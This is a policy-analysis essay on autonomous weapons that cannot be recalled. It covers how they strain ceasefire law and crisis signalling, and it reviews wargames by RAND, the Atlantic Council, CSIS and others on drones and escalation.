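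| 37 | An armistice may cover the whole war, or only some forces in a fixed area. |
| 38 | The parties must notify their authorities and troops officially and "in good time". Fighting stops immediately after the notification or on a fixed date. |
| 39 | The parties settle in the terms what contact they will allow with and between the inhabitants of the war zone. |
| 40 | After a serious violation by one party, the other may denounce the armistice and, in urgent cases, resume fighting at once. |
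| 41 | If private persons break the terms on their own initiative, the injured party may only demand their punishment or, if necessary, compensation. |

If a military drone attacks after its government has ordered a halt, the attack is more likely to count as a violation by the state than as one by private persons, which Article 41 covers. Members of the armed forces launched the drone, and Article 3 of the Convention makes a state responsible for everything that members of its forces do. If the attack is a violation by the state, the victim's rights depend on whether it was "serious".

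The Regulations do not define "serious". A stray torpedo that sinks a troopship is serious if seriousness depends on the damage, but may not be if it depends on intent. The state could also argue that its forces acted only when they launched the weapon, while the war was still on. Few people would say that a shell already in the air when an armistice began had broken it.

This defence is weaker for a weapon that can attack for a month, because its owner has had time to warn the other side. Article 38 supports the same conclusion. Its drafters had soldiers in mind and assumed that a government could notify its forces. A government that agrees to an immediate halt while it has weapons it cannot communicate with makes a promise it cannot keep, when it could have asked for a later date.

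The compensation in Article 41 may still be the more sensible remedy for an accident, even if the state is to blame. Two governments could agree to it in advance. They would have good reason to write their own rule, because the 1907 Regulations cover only war on land and bind a state only if every party to the war has joined the Convention. Many recent ceasefires have also begun with a social media announcement and little agreed text. Many lawyers now think that the UN Charter's ban on force limits the right to resume fighting.

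### Terms that allow for late attacks

A ceasefire agreement can set a grace period during which late attacks do not entitle the victim to resume the war, much as the Treaty of Ghent's regional deadlines did for captures at sea. The period has to be longer than the remaining life of the weapons it covers. Ten hours would be enough for a Harpy, which can fly for up to nine. A submarine drone might require a month, and few governments would agree to tolerate a month of sinkings.

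A grace period also encourages new launches, because an attack in its eighth hour looks the same whether the weapon took off before or after the deadline. The parties can avoid this by ending launches before they end attacks. If Russia and Ukraine had stopped launching long-range drones 15 hours before their May ceasefire, a drone with that much flying time would have come down by the time the ceasefire began. But leaders often announce a ceasefire only hours ahead, and people die during any extra hours of waiting.

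Each side could list the weapons it cannot contact, giving each weapon's type, launch time, patrol area and the latest time it could still be active. The Minsk II agreement of February 2015 is a partial precedent. It named specific weapon systems and how far each had to withdraw, according to Popular Science's *The past and future of the drones that monitored ceasefires in Ukraine*. Some artillery had to move back 30 miles, and longer-range rocket launchers 87 miles.

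Listing hidden weapons is harder because the enemy could use the list to find them. A government could instead give a sealed list to a mediator, who would open it only after an attack, so the government could not then invent a lost weapon. It could still pad the list with nonexistent weapons to use as later excuses, so the agreement would also have to require it to account for every entry once the weapons' operating time ran out.

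Horowitz and Scharre suggest direct liaison channels between militaries, so that one side can ask about an autonomous vehicle's behaviour and the other can explain what to expect. They think private talks put less pressure on leaders to look strong, but admit such talks are hardest when trust is lowest.

During a ceasefire, the most useful message would be a warning before the attack. If a government warns that three of its drones are still flying towards a port and gives their route, the other side can shoot them down or move its ships. A government that was cheating would be reluctant to send that warning because it would spoil the attack. So the warning is much better evidence of an accident than an explanation given afterwards, even if the drones get through.

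The parties could agree to pay for damage caused by their stray weapons without admitting that the attack was deliberate. Payment would help the victim's leaders justify not retaliating, and it would give the owner a reason to send out fewer weapons that it cannot recall. It will not deter a party from deliberately breaking the ceasefire if that party values hitting the target more than the money it would owe.

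Compensation has worked after an attack even though nobody could fully check the attacker's explanation. In May 1987, during the Iran–Iraq War, an Iraqi aircraft hit the American frigate Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. Iraq said the pilot had mistaken the ship for an Iranian one, but it did not let American investigators question him. The United States accepted the explanation anyway, and in 1989 Iraq agreed to pay about $27 million to the families of the dead. The United States did not want Iran to win the war, so it had little to gain from a fight with Iraq.

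## Signalling in a crisis with weapons that cannot be withdrawn

In a crisis, governments often move forces forward to show that they are ready to fight, and pull them back to show restraint. In October 1962, several Soviet ships carrying weapons to Cuba stopped or turned round before they reached the American blockade. Moscow could order this by radio, and Washington could see it happen. The four Soviet submarines in the area were much less useful for showing restraint, because they were hidden and hard to contact.

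An armed submarine drone without a communications link cannot be recalled, and it has no crew to use their judgement. If leaders decide to show restraint while it is out, they can bring their warships home, but the drone may still attack. If it sinks a ship, the rival may conclude that the withdrawal was a trick.

### Threats need assurances

The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat contains a promise. "One more step and I shoot" works only if the other person believes that stopping will prevent the shot, because someone who expects to be shot either way has no reason to stop.

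Schelling also distinguished deterrence, which is meant to keep a rival from starting something, from compellence, which is meant to make a rival do something, such as withdraw its troops. Compellence often involves harm that has already begun or soon will, so the rival has to believe that giving in will stop it.

A weapon beyond recall can make the threat stronger and the promise weaker. Let p be the chance that the rival suffers harm if it defies the threat, q the chance that it suffers the same harm if it complies, H the cost of that harm, and V the cost of giving in. If nothing else matters to the rival, it should give in when:

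**V < (p − q) × H**

Suppose that H is 100. The percentages below are invented.

| Weapons sent forward | Chance of harm if the rival defies (p) | Chance of harm if it complies (q) | (p − q) × H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner can recall them, and might back down | 50% | 0% | 50 |
| No recall, and they roam in search of targets | 90% | 70% | 20 |
| No recall, but they attack only ships that cross a line | 90% | 5% | 85 |

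If the rival loses 30 by giving in, it will yield to the recallable weapons and to those that guard a line. It will defy the roaming weapons, even though defying them is much more dangerous than defying the recallable ones, because giving in would protect it so little.

A state that guards a line with weapons it cannot recall can still keep a promise not to attack a rival that complies, since the rival can stay safe by not crossing. Such weapons therefore suit a demand such as "do not enter this strait" better than "withdraw your fleet". This works only if the weapons can tell where the line is. A weapon that strays because of a navigation fault could attack a rival that has complied. The weapons also become a problem once the two sides settle their dispute and ships need to cross the line.

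### Giving up control on purpose

Some strategists have argued that losing control can be an advantage. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. The strategist Herman Kahn described a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window. If the other driver sees this, they have to swerve, because no one else can prevent the crash. By the same logic, a government that sends out weapons it cannot recall leaves its rival with the last chance to avoid a clash.

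In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling described the "threat that leaves something to chance". A threat to start a nuclear war on purpose is hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal, but a state can more credibly threaten to let a crisis continue, with some risk that it gets out of hand. Both sides share the danger, which grows until one of them backs down.

Schelling's argument works best if the danger ends when one side gives way, but weapons that cannot be recalled remain dangerous after that. Suppose that a group of submarine drones creates a 1% risk of war each day, and that the rival gives way after five days. If the owner can recall the drones at that point, the total risk is about 4.9%. If the drones must stay out for 30 days, it is about 26%, and roughly four-fifths of that risk comes after the rival has given way.

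The political scientist James Fearon, in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), distinguished two kinds of costly signal that leaders can use to make a threat believable. They tie their hands when they create consequences they will suffer if they back down, such as the anger of voters who heard them promise to fight. They sink costs when they spend in advance, for example by mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war.

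Unrecallable weapons fit neither of Fearon's categories well. The money spent on them is a sunk cost, but it may be small. Kai Quek, in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added two kinds of cost to Fearon's and tested all four in experiments. Each could make a signal more credible when the costs were high, but Quek reports an effect at low cost for only one of the new kinds. Deploying a cheap drone may therefore be weak evidence of its owner's resolve. Simmons-Elder, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue that replacing soldiers with autonomous weapons reduces the loss of life in an offensive war, which makes the war easier to wage politically. They expect this to make small conflicts between equal powers more likely, with a risk that these escalate. Replacing soldiers also weakens the signal, because an invader can destroy a drone without killing anyone. When the United States sent extra troops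 to West Berlin in 1961, Moscow knew that an invasion would kill Americans and that Washington would find this very hard to ignore.

The weapons also tie their owner's hands differently from the public promises in Fearon's account. A leader who has made a public promise can still back down and accept the voters' anger, and if the rival gives in, the voters have no reason to be angry. A drone out of contact may attack even if its owner decides to back down or the rival has already given in.

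Leaders may not want such a commitment. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) argues that many warnings about AI and nuclear war overlook how much leaders want to avoid tying their hands, so that they can control escalation themselves. Horowitz cites political scientist Dan Reiter's book *Untied Hands* (2025), which is about how states stay out of the wrong wars.

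This is a good reply to the idea that governments will give up recall to look tough, but a weaker reply to the worry about recall in general, because militaries mostly accept losing contact with their weapons for other reasons, such as jamming and stealth. A president could order submarine drones forward as a warning without knowing that nobody can call them back. The rival would not know this either, so the loss of control would bring no bargaining advantage.

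### What the rival has to know

Irrevocability strengthens a threat only if the rival knows about it, believes it and still has time to comply. President Nixon's mining of Haiphong in 1972 met all three conditions, because the announcement and the minelaying were public and foreign ships had time to leave.

The Soviet Union reportedly built Perimeter, a "dead hand" meant to ensure retaliation if an American attack killed the Soviet leadership, and kept it secret from the United States. According to *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019), officers would switch the system on in a crisis, and its sensors would then monitor Soviet territory for nuclear explosions. If they detected one and the General Staff sent no order to halt within a set time, somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour, the system would pass the authority to launch to duty officers in a bunker. Former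 Soviet officials disagree about how automatic it was and whether it ever entered service.

A secret system like Perimeter cannot deter anyone. According to former officers, its purpose was to calm the Soviet leaders. If they knew that retaliation would follow even after their deaths, they would feel less pressure to launch on an uncertain warning. Hiding an irrevocable commitment can therefore make sense even though it sends no signal to the enemy.

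A hidden undersea weapon has the same weakness, because it survives only if the rival doesn't find it, and a rival that doesn't know about it can't be impressed by it. Steven Sacks's *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (2023) describes a Chinese concept called "latent warfare", in which autonomous weapons wait at important locations until someone activates them to attack. Such weapons may be useful once a war starts, but they don't work as a signal before then.

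The owner of such weapons could announce that they exist without saying where they are. The rival would then know about the danger but could not comply, because it would not know which waters to avoid. If the owner names the area, the rival knows where to search. Minelayers face the same choice, but a minefield can stay dangerous after the enemy learns where it is, whereas a submarine drone is much easier to destroy once the enemy has found it.

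#### Why a rival might not believe it

Even a public announcement may not convince anyone, because a weapon's autonomy is mostly in its software. A navy cannot easily show that a drone has no working receiver, as Kahn's driver can show that he has removed the steering wheel. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green compare automation that a state cannot demonstrate to "tearing out the steering wheel" without being able to throw it out of the window. The state gives up control without convincing its opponent, which makes the crisis more dangerous.

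A rival also has good reason to suspect a secret recall code, because the ideal weapon for a government making threats is one that it can stop but that the rival thinks nobody can. Once the rival offers to comply, the government needs to make the opposite claim, that it can call off the attack. The rival will find this hard to believe if the government has spent a week insisting that it has no control.

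Sacks, a US Marine Corps reserve officer, thinks governments should test autonomous weapons openly so that rivals can see how they behave. He imagines a naval blockade enforced by autonomous weapons that attack any foreign craft within a set distance. If a rival's crewed ships approach, the outcome depends on whether the weapons behave predictably and whether the defender has convinced the rival that they do.

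| | The rival is convinced | The rival is not convinced |
|---|---|---|
| **The weapons are predictable** | Tripwire deterrence | Single-side uncertainty |
| **The weapons are unpredictable** | Tripwire bluff | Brinkmanship deterrence |

Sacks considers tripwire deterrence the most stable case because both sides know where the line is and what will happen if it is crossed. A tripwire bluff is stable only until the rival discovers the bluff. In brinkmanship, neither side knows what the weapons will do.

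Open testing also teaches the rival how to beat the weapons. Nathan Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, argues that a perfectly predictable autonomous weapon would be vulnerable to a more adaptable one, so militaries will always leave some unpredictability in. If Leys is right, few blockades will be pure tripwires. Sacks's framework also ends with the rival's decision whether to cross the line. If the two governments reach a deal instead, the blockade has to let ships through, but even predictable weapons will sink them if nobody can send the weapons new orders.

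#### Time to comply

A rival that decides to give in needs time to call off its own forces. Suppose a government demands that a rival withdraw its fleet within 24 hours, and sends out drones that will start attacking at the deadline. If the rival's leaders take 12 hours to decide and the ships need 18 hours to leave, the drones will attack a fleet that is already going home. If the government had a working link to the drones, it could see the ships turning and extend the deadline.

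The rival may also have lost contact with some of its own weapons. If a submarine drone surfaces once a week, its government may need several days to meet a demand to pull it back, however frightened it is. The government making the threat will see only that the drone has not moved.

### Bombers and missiles

Cold War leaders could use bombers to send a signal and then withdraw it. Crews could take off with nuclear weapons, fly towards the Soviet Union and turn round if no attack order came. In October 1969 Nixon secretly raised the readiness of American nuclear forces, hoping that Soviet leaders would notice and press North Vietnam to make concessions. Late that month nuclear-armed B-52s flew patrols. North Vietnam did not give way, but Nixon was able to end the alert a few days later because the bombers could return and land.

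Leaders cannot send a ballistic missile halfway to its target and wait for an answer, as they can with a bomber. Before launch, they can raise a missile unit's readiness or send mobile launchers out of their bases, and they can reverse both steps. Missiles are also more reliable for retaliation, because air defences can shoot down a bomber long before it arrives.

A weapon's flight time also matters to the defender. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, point out that American and Soviet officers repeatedly received false warnings of nuclear attack and had time to check them. Bombers and cruise missiles took several hours to arrive, while ballistic missiles took 10 to 30 minutes. A long flight helped the defender find out whether an attack was real. If the attacker had sent bombers, it also had time to recall them.

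Some uncrewed aircraft could be better at signalling than crewed bombers because they can stay airborne longer. Horowitz and colleagues note that B-2 crews have flown missions of about 40 hours at most, while uncrewed aircraft have flown for 80 hours. A government could keep an uncrewed aircraft near a rival's border for days and bring it home when the crisis eased, as long as the communications link held. Programming the aircraft to fly home when it loses contact would help, but Horowitz and colleagues warn that this cannot always guarantee control. In 2011, Iran captured an American RQ-170 stealth drone that had come down on its territory.

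Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead, shows why recall matters for a slow weapon. Horowitz and colleagues found no evidence that Poseidon (which they call by its older name, Status-6) can select its own targets, so it does not meet the definition of an autonomous weapon. At its reported top speed of 70 knots, it would take about 41 hours to reach New York from the Denmark Strait, between Greenland and Iceland, and about 57 hours from the Barents Sea. If Russia could not recall it, the two governments might agree to end the war within a day of launch and still be unable to prevent the explosion. Even if it could be recalled, the order might not reach it under water.

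The two-day journey gives the United States time to make concessions, but they would not save New York because the weapon cannot be recalled. A faster missile would at least spare leaders two days of negotiating over a strike they could no longer prevent. Autonomous weapons without a communications link create the same problem on a smaller scale. They can stay out as long as a bomber, or far longer, but their owner cannot call them back, just as it could not call back a ballistic missile.

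### Speed is a separate problem

Much of the writing about autonomous weapons in crises is about speed. Altmann and Sauer, two German researchers who favour a ban, imagine two rival powers' swarms of autonomous weapons facing each other at close range. Each swarm would have to respond to signs of attack within a fraction of a second or risk destruction. If one swarm's software mistook a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame, it might open fire and the other swarm might fire back before anyone understood what had happened.

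Altmann and Sauer compare opposing autonomous weapons to trading programs that react to each other on financial markets. On 6 May 2010, such programs played an essential part in a "flash crash" in which American share prices plunged. Automatic circuit breakers then paused the high-speed trading. A stock exchange can impose a pause because it has authority over everyone who trades there, but no one has such authority over rival states. Altmann and Sauer conclude that "some remainder of human slowness is a good thing".

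In a talk summarised in *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, Horowitz said that fighting at machine speed can help a country win faster but also make it lose faster. Horowitz and colleagues add that leaders who fear a sudden defeat may escalate early, even to nuclear weapons, while they still can.

Altmann and Sauer accept that their mechanism needs two sides with similar weapons, so it would not apply to a war against a much weaker opponent. Automation could also slow a crisis down. Horowitz argued in 2026 that software that detects a missile launch sooner would give leaders more time to think.

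Militaries have used fixed and ship-mounted autonomous defences against missiles and shells for decades without a runaway war. This is also somewhat reassuring, but it is weak evidence about two swarms of attack drones, and weaker evidence about weapons that nobody can contact. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, an interview from March 2026, Horowitz said that about 40 militaries had deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. Altmann and Sauer wrote in 2017 that such weapons were not yet operational. The two accounts differ mostly because Altmann and Sauer do not count these defences.

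Horowitz concludes in a 2026 article that the evidence is too thin to support even a weak empirical claim about how AI will affect nuclear stability. He expects the outcome to depend largely on how confident nuclear powers are that they could retaliate after a first strike. Those that feel vulnerable, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, may accept riskier automation. A similar pattern seems likely for weapons that cannot be recalled, although Horowitz does not discuss them. A government that expects to lose its communications early in a war has the most reason to buy weapons that work without them, and it will also find it hardest to stop its forces when it wants to calm a crisis.

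#### Fast but reachable, slow but unreachable

*When Speed Kills* (2019), an earlier paper by Horowitz, treats speed and human control as separate issues. It examines the potential for faster operations and for less human control over battlefield choices, according to *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills* from GovAI, an AI governance research centre. Losing the ability to recall a weapon is one form of reduced human control, and it can happen at any speed.

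Two American naval weapons that Leys discusses show the difference. The Phalanx, a gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship, has a crew a few metres away, but they could lose the ship if the gun had to wait for their approval. The CAPTOR mine could wait for months before it attacked, so commanders had plenty of time to change their minds but no easy way to send it a new order.

| | Owner can reach the weapon | Owner cannot reach the weapon |
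|---|---|---|
| **Decisions take seconds** | Phalanx gun firing at a missile | Jammed drone swarm returning fire |
| **Attack comes after hours or weeks** | Harop with a satellite link | Submarine drone on patrol |

Speed puts pressure on leaders at the start of a crisis, because a few seconds of mistaken firing could begin a war that neither side wanted. Loss of recall does more harm later, when leaders have found a compromise and want to show that they mean it. A remedy for one problem may not solve the other. A radio link to a fast swarm does not help if the shooting is over before anyone can use it, and slower, more careful software does not help an owner bring a submarine drone home.

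A weapon with no link to an operator cannot be recalled, but Altmann and Sauer note that it avoids the delay between an operator's command and the weapon's response, which gives it an edge over a remotely controlled opponent. A military might therefore remove the link to gain a second or two in combat, even where nobody is jamming it. In March 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, said that the United States would delegate lethal authority to machines only for things faster than human reaction, such as cyber or electronic warfare. He added that it might have to reconsider if it faced a competitor more willing to delegate.

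## What wargames have found

In a wargame, people play leaders in an invented crisis. Teams read a briefing and decide what to do, and umpires tell them the results, usually over several rounds called turns or moves. War on the Rocks, an American website about defence, describes wargaming as a way to study how people decide under stress, against an opponent and with incomplete information. Real cases are scarce, so games are one of the few ways to watch people make decisions about autonomous weapons.

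A wargame can bring out a reaction that planners had not expected, or reveal that two teams read the same event differently, but it cannot show how likely either is in a real war. No lives depend on the players' choices, another group might choose differently, and many results follow from the umpires' assumptions. Groups often play a detailed scenario only once, and so much happens in it that nobody can be sure which events affected the outcome.

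Some researchers get round this by running simpler games many times. According to the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent*, researchers running experimental wargames focus on a few features, such as whether players have advice from AI, and can collect results from dozens or even hundreds of games. They can then trace cause and effect more reliably, but they have to leave out much of what makes a real crisis complicated.

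### Attacks on uncrewed craft

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a RAND report, describes a wargame set in a future East Asia where China, the United States and American allies have deployed AI and uncrewed vehicles in large numbers. A December 2020 article from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Tokyo recounts the game's moves.

China began by declaring it would impose its will on the region. The United States responded with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, a central AI system that helped China make decisions. This had little effect because China's carriers were not very modern. Japan and the United States then held large exercises around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. They set their warships' missile defences to work fully autonomously, but China only watched.

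China next imposed a limited blockade of Japan, and its AI sent one destroyer to a single port. The American players were bewildered and saw no point in it, and the blockade failed. China then began unrestricted submarine warfare and also used AI and ship-launched drones to keep Japanese civilian vessels in port. An uncrewed Japanese cargo ship sank as a result.

Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft. The two allies considered this unacceptable and sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the game. China retaliated with a full-scale missile attack on the fleets around the Senkakus. Some missiles got through the fleets' defences and killed people on the ships. Japan and the United States pulled their ships out of range, and China declared victory. The American players said they would have considered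 attacking China's aircraft carriers if the game had continued.

The Sasakawa Peace Foundation suggests that attacking an uncrewed cargo ship and uncrewed aircraft may have seemed low-risk because nobody would die. But the attacks drew in the forces that sank the submarine. China's players could have thought their attacks were too limited to start a war, while their opponents were adding up the losses.

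RAND drew a broader lesson by asking whether people or machines made most of each side's decisions, and whether the forces it had in the fighting were mostly people or machines.

| | Mostly machines in the fighting | Mostly people in the fighting |
|---|---|---|
| **People mostly decide** | Escalation less likely, and mistakes cost less | In between |
| **Machines mostly decide** | In between | Escalation extremely likely, and mistakes cost more |

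The reasoning is that people can catch a mistake before it leads to an attack and a government feels less need to avenge a lost machine than a lost crew. Japan and the United States mostly combined human decisions with uncrewed forces, while China let AI make many decisions but still sent people to sea. The Sasakawa article describes only these two combinations, so the "in between" entries are an inference from the same reasoning.

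One game is weak evidence for the grid. China and its opponents differed in their aims as well as their machines, since China was trying to change the situation and the others were trying to preserve it. The side where people were mostly in charge also chose to sink a crewed submarine, so although it may have been less likely to escalate by mistake, it still escalated deliberately. Its caution also put it at a military disadvantage, because it spent much of the game reacting to China's moves.

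A submarine drone that is out of contact makes its own decisions and carries no crew, so it would rank as a medium risk on the grid. That rating may be too low. The owner loses no crew if the drone sinks, but if it hits a crewed warship, the deaths give the other side a reason to retaliate.

RAND also reports that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. In the Sasakawa summary, misunderstanding seems to have mattered more than speed. The Americans had plenty of time to consider the single destroyer and still could not work out its purpose.

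#### Autonomy as a signal

Players in the RAND game signalled resolve by changing how autonomous their systems were during the conflict, as Japan and the United States did with their missile defences. A ship's crew can withdraw that signal in a moment by changing the setting back, but nobody can recall a drone that has left port and cannot be reached.

In a wargame, an umpire can tell the other team about a change of settings. According to a 2024 CNAS report on uncrewed systems, real rivals cannot readily verify whether a system is working autonomously or by remote control.

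RAND found in its wargame that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones. This gives some support to the idea, drawn from the example of American troops in Cold War Berlin, that risking soldiers' lives makes a commitment more believable. But RAND also found that other countries may not see a switch to uncrewed forces as a weaker commitment, so the effect may be small.

### Drones as a lower-stakes step

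The loss of a drone can also help to calm a crisis. In *Uncrewed but Confident*, Shugart (2024) argues that a country can put pressure on a rival by destroying its drone, and that the rival can leave this unanswered more easily than a death. Shugart, a retired US Navy submarine officer, had run an exercise on uncrewed systems for CNAS with Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at Stanford's Hoover Institution.

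Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* describes a wargame set in about 2030, in which the United States sends an aircraft carrier and its escorts to the South China Sea to support the Philippines against Chinese incursions. Both powers also have large forces of small uncrewed submarines, surface vessels and aircraft, controlled by remote operators or onboard AI. Experts played out the crisis to see whether various safety rules for these craft would help.

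The participants concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt such rules even if China refused or broke them. Shugart told Breaking Defense that the United States would give up little, because it would probably program its vehicles to behave that way anyway. But the exercise also suggested that the rules might have little effect once a serious crisis began, because one or both governments might set them aside to use drones for risky moves they would not ask a crew to make. CNAS describes uncrewed systems as a possible "half-rung" on the escalation ladder, the series of steps that leads from a dispute to a war.

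Two real incidents fit this idea. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea and then struck it, causing the loss of the drone. The United States protested, and the dispute soon faded. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with a crewed American spy plane near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, the American plane made an emergency landing on the island, and China held the crew there for eleven days. The 2001 collision caused the more serious crisis, but neither incident led to war, so they show only that the loss of a drone is easier to settle than a collision involving a crew.

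Shugart describes a possible stability-instability paradox, in which governments that expect to lose only machines may clash more often but find it easier to stop before a war. In the RAND game, the clashes became more frequent, but the players did not stop. Attacking only machines helps limit escalation only if both sides agree on how serious such an attack is, and the Chinese players seem to have considered sinking an uncrewed cargo ship less serious than the Japanese and American players did.

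The argument also concerns attacks on drones. A government can choose not to retaliate when it loses a drone, but it cannot make its rival treat the sinking of a crewed ship as less serious because a drone sank it.

### A frigate sunk by an unknown weapon

The Atlantic Council's Aquatic Tiger game, played over two days in November 2025, came closest to this problem. It examined whether long-range submarine drones could help the United States defend Taiwan. The players were former military, intelligence and defence officials, scholars and industry experts. A former senior Pentagon official led the American team, and a former intelligence analyst who specialised in China's military led the Chinese team. A third group ran the game, judged the results and played the other countries.

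The game began a few years in the future, after a Chinese military aircraft had crashed in a collision with a Taiwanese drone and Chinese fighters had shot down three more drones. In the first turn, China imposed a "quarantine" that required all cargo for Taiwan to go through mainland Chinese ports for inspection. The American team sent surveillance forces to the area, including submarine drones, but China did not change its plans. The US military operated most of these drones, contractors and research groups operated some, and the government ran a few that it could deny owning.

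In the second turn, Taiwan's coast guard began escorting ships through the quarantine, and a Chinese frigate sank a coast guard vessel. Soon after, the frigate exploded and sank, apparently after a torpedo or an underwater drone hit it. Garlauskas, who directed the game, does not say whose weapon it was. The Chinese team assumed the United States was involved. It declared a full blockade, struck military bases in Taiwan and began destroying any submarine drones it found in the strait.

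By the third turn, China and the United States were at war around Taiwan. China still hoped to avoid an all-out war but warned Washington that it had deployed part of its nuclear forces. Chinese forces destroyed American drones in the Taiwan Strait faster than replacements could arrive, but swarms of American drones sank Chinese warships in the Luzon Strait, between Taiwan and the Philippines. When the game ended, the conflict was still growing, with "no end in sight".

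The sinking of the frigate is more relevant to the recall problem than the rest of the fighting. The Chinese team could not see who had attacked the ship, but it did not hesitate. It assumed the explanation it already expected, then used force, partly to make the United States back off. If a drone had sunk the frigate after Washington ordered a halt, the Chinese players would have had the same evidence and probably the same suspicion.

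Garlauskas nevertheless lists the drones' unclear ownership as an advantage that limits the risk of escalation. This may be true when the drones only do surveillance, since a government can ignore a surveillance drone it cannot trace. The leader of the American team was less hopeful about attacks, writing that ambiguity lost much of its political value once China assumed the drones were American.

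Who owned the drones would also have affected China's response. According to Drew Holliday, who led the Chinese team, Beijing would probably treat an attack by Taiwan's own drones as part of a domestic conflict and might avoid striking American forces. An American attack would be more likely to lead to a wider exchange of fire. If nobody could identify a submarine drone, China would therefore have to decide how strongly to retaliate without knowing whose drone it was.

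#### Weak signals

The American team's leader distinguished between moving forces before a war to send a message and moving them to gain a good position. Submarine drones were much better for gaining position. Rivals and allies could not see them, and their cameras, on masts about a metre high, did not produce pictures that would impress the public. Other aircraft and ships did that better. Holliday thought the drones might affect how China fought but not whether it fought.

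The two team leaders thus agreed with the argument that hidden weapons make poor threats. Neither team tested whether withdrawing the drones could show restraint.

The umpires' assumptions also mattered. They ruled that a single drone could do only limited damage to a large ship because its warhead was small and it manoeuvred poorly. The American team's leader later thought this ruling undervalued large numbers of drones used as a "mobile minefield". In discussions after the game, participants also suggested using them to block Chinese ports from a distance. Such a minefield would be hard to call off if peace came, but the game did not even explore who would authorise each drone's attack.

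Albacore, a company that develops underwater drones, gave money and technical advice for the game, although the Atlantic Council kept control of the findings. The findings described the drones as useful but not decisive, so there is little sign that the funding biased them in Albacore's favor. The funding may have influenced the choice of subject, because a drone maker has more interest in how drones help to win a war than in how they behave when it ends.

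### When the weapon makes a mistake

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger game about an accidental attack, played from the side of the weapon's owner. In it, 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, advised an American president during a crisis near the Taiwan Strait. Many small vessels of China's maritime militia, a civilian fleet that supports the Chinese navy, were close to an American aircraft carrier. The president's priorities were, in order, to protect American lives, limit damage to the carrier and its escorts, and avoid escalation.

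In the first move, each team recommended a response and set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. A randomly assigned briefing described the weapon as either accurate or inaccurate and its crew as either well or poorly trained. In the second move, every team learned that the president had used the weapon, regardless of what the team had advised. It had not worked as intended and had caused casualties among the Chinese militia. China's aim, also assigned at random, was now either to escalate or to keep things as they were.

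The weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no measurable effect on the teams' recommendations, but China's attitude affected how the teams responded after the misfire. Each comparison had 24 teams per side, enough to reliably detect only large effects, so accuracy may still matter somewhat. Even so, experts who learned that a weapon was inaccurate did not clearly restrict its use.

This is the closest any of these games came to an attack that a government had not wanted. Unlike in a failed recall, the president had chosen to use the weapon that day, and the American players knew at once that their own weapon was responsible. The Chinese side had no players, so the game could not show whether a real victim would believe the attack was an accident.

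### Not knowing how a rival uses AI

The American players in the RAND game could see what China's forces did but could not understand why its AI acted as it did. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports an attempt to measure whether such ignorance makes a crisis worse. Benjamin Jensen and colleagues ran two exercises in early 2023 with 29 players who each had at least ten years of national security experience.

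All the players led Green, a nuclear power with a small ally called Orange. Purple, another nuclear power, disputed territory at sea with Orange. The researchers invented the countries so that opinions about China or Russia would affect the players' choices less. They randomly split the players between two rooms, with briefings that differed only in the intelligence on Purple's AI. Players in one room knew how much AI Purple used across its military, intelligence and foreign policy, while those in the other knew that Purple had such systems but not how it used them.

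Purple was controlled by a script instead of players and escalated in every round whatever Green did, though Green's players did not know this. In the first round, each player picked three responses from a menu of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options. In the second, Purple fired cruise missiles at an airfield and a naval base in Orange, killing about 20 of Orange's military personnel and four of Green's advisers. In the third, it struck Green itself, hitting satellites, early-warning radars and bomber bases, and threatened to use nuclear weapons. In the last two rounds, players chose a military response and said which part of Purple's network they would attack.

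| | Purple's AI known | Purple's AI unknown | Statistically significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average strength of the first response | Similar | Similar | No |
| Favoured target | Decision-making systems | Weapons | No |
| Estimated risk of nuclear escalation | Similar | Similar | No |
| Response to the attacks in round three | Limited strikes | Stronger strikes, but not nuclear | Yes |

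CSIS concluded that AI did not fundamentally change how people handle a crisis, and it criticised earlier warnings for relying on literature reviews, imagined scenarios and "illustrative wargames". The CSIS exercises were better designed to find causes than RAND's game, but 29 players are too few to rule out much. If half the players in one room chose a response, a standard test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if more than nine in ten in the other room chose it. Players also discussed their choices with others in the room, so their answers were not fully independent.

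The one clear difference may also be due to chance, because CSIS reports at least six statistical comparisons. If knowing about Purple's AI had no effect and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 26% chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level. Uncertainty plausibly made players act more forcefully, since those in the second room said they wanted to make up for what they did not know. There was weak evidence of this in the first round too, when 60% of their choices were of medium strength, against 36% in the other room. But someone would have to repeat the experiment to be confident of the effect.

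CSIS acknowledges several of these limits. It calls for more players, more people from outside the United States, and versions in which the rival has no AI or has more of it. The researchers varied what players knew about AI across a whole government, and most of that AI helps people analyse information. They did not vary whether a weapon could be recalled.

Some players feared that an attack on Purple's communications would leave its AI with old information, so that it gave even worse advice. The same attack could stop Purple's leaders from reaching their own weapons to recall them, as American strikes on Iranian command posts may have done to Iran's leaders in 2026. CSIS does not report that any player raised this danger.

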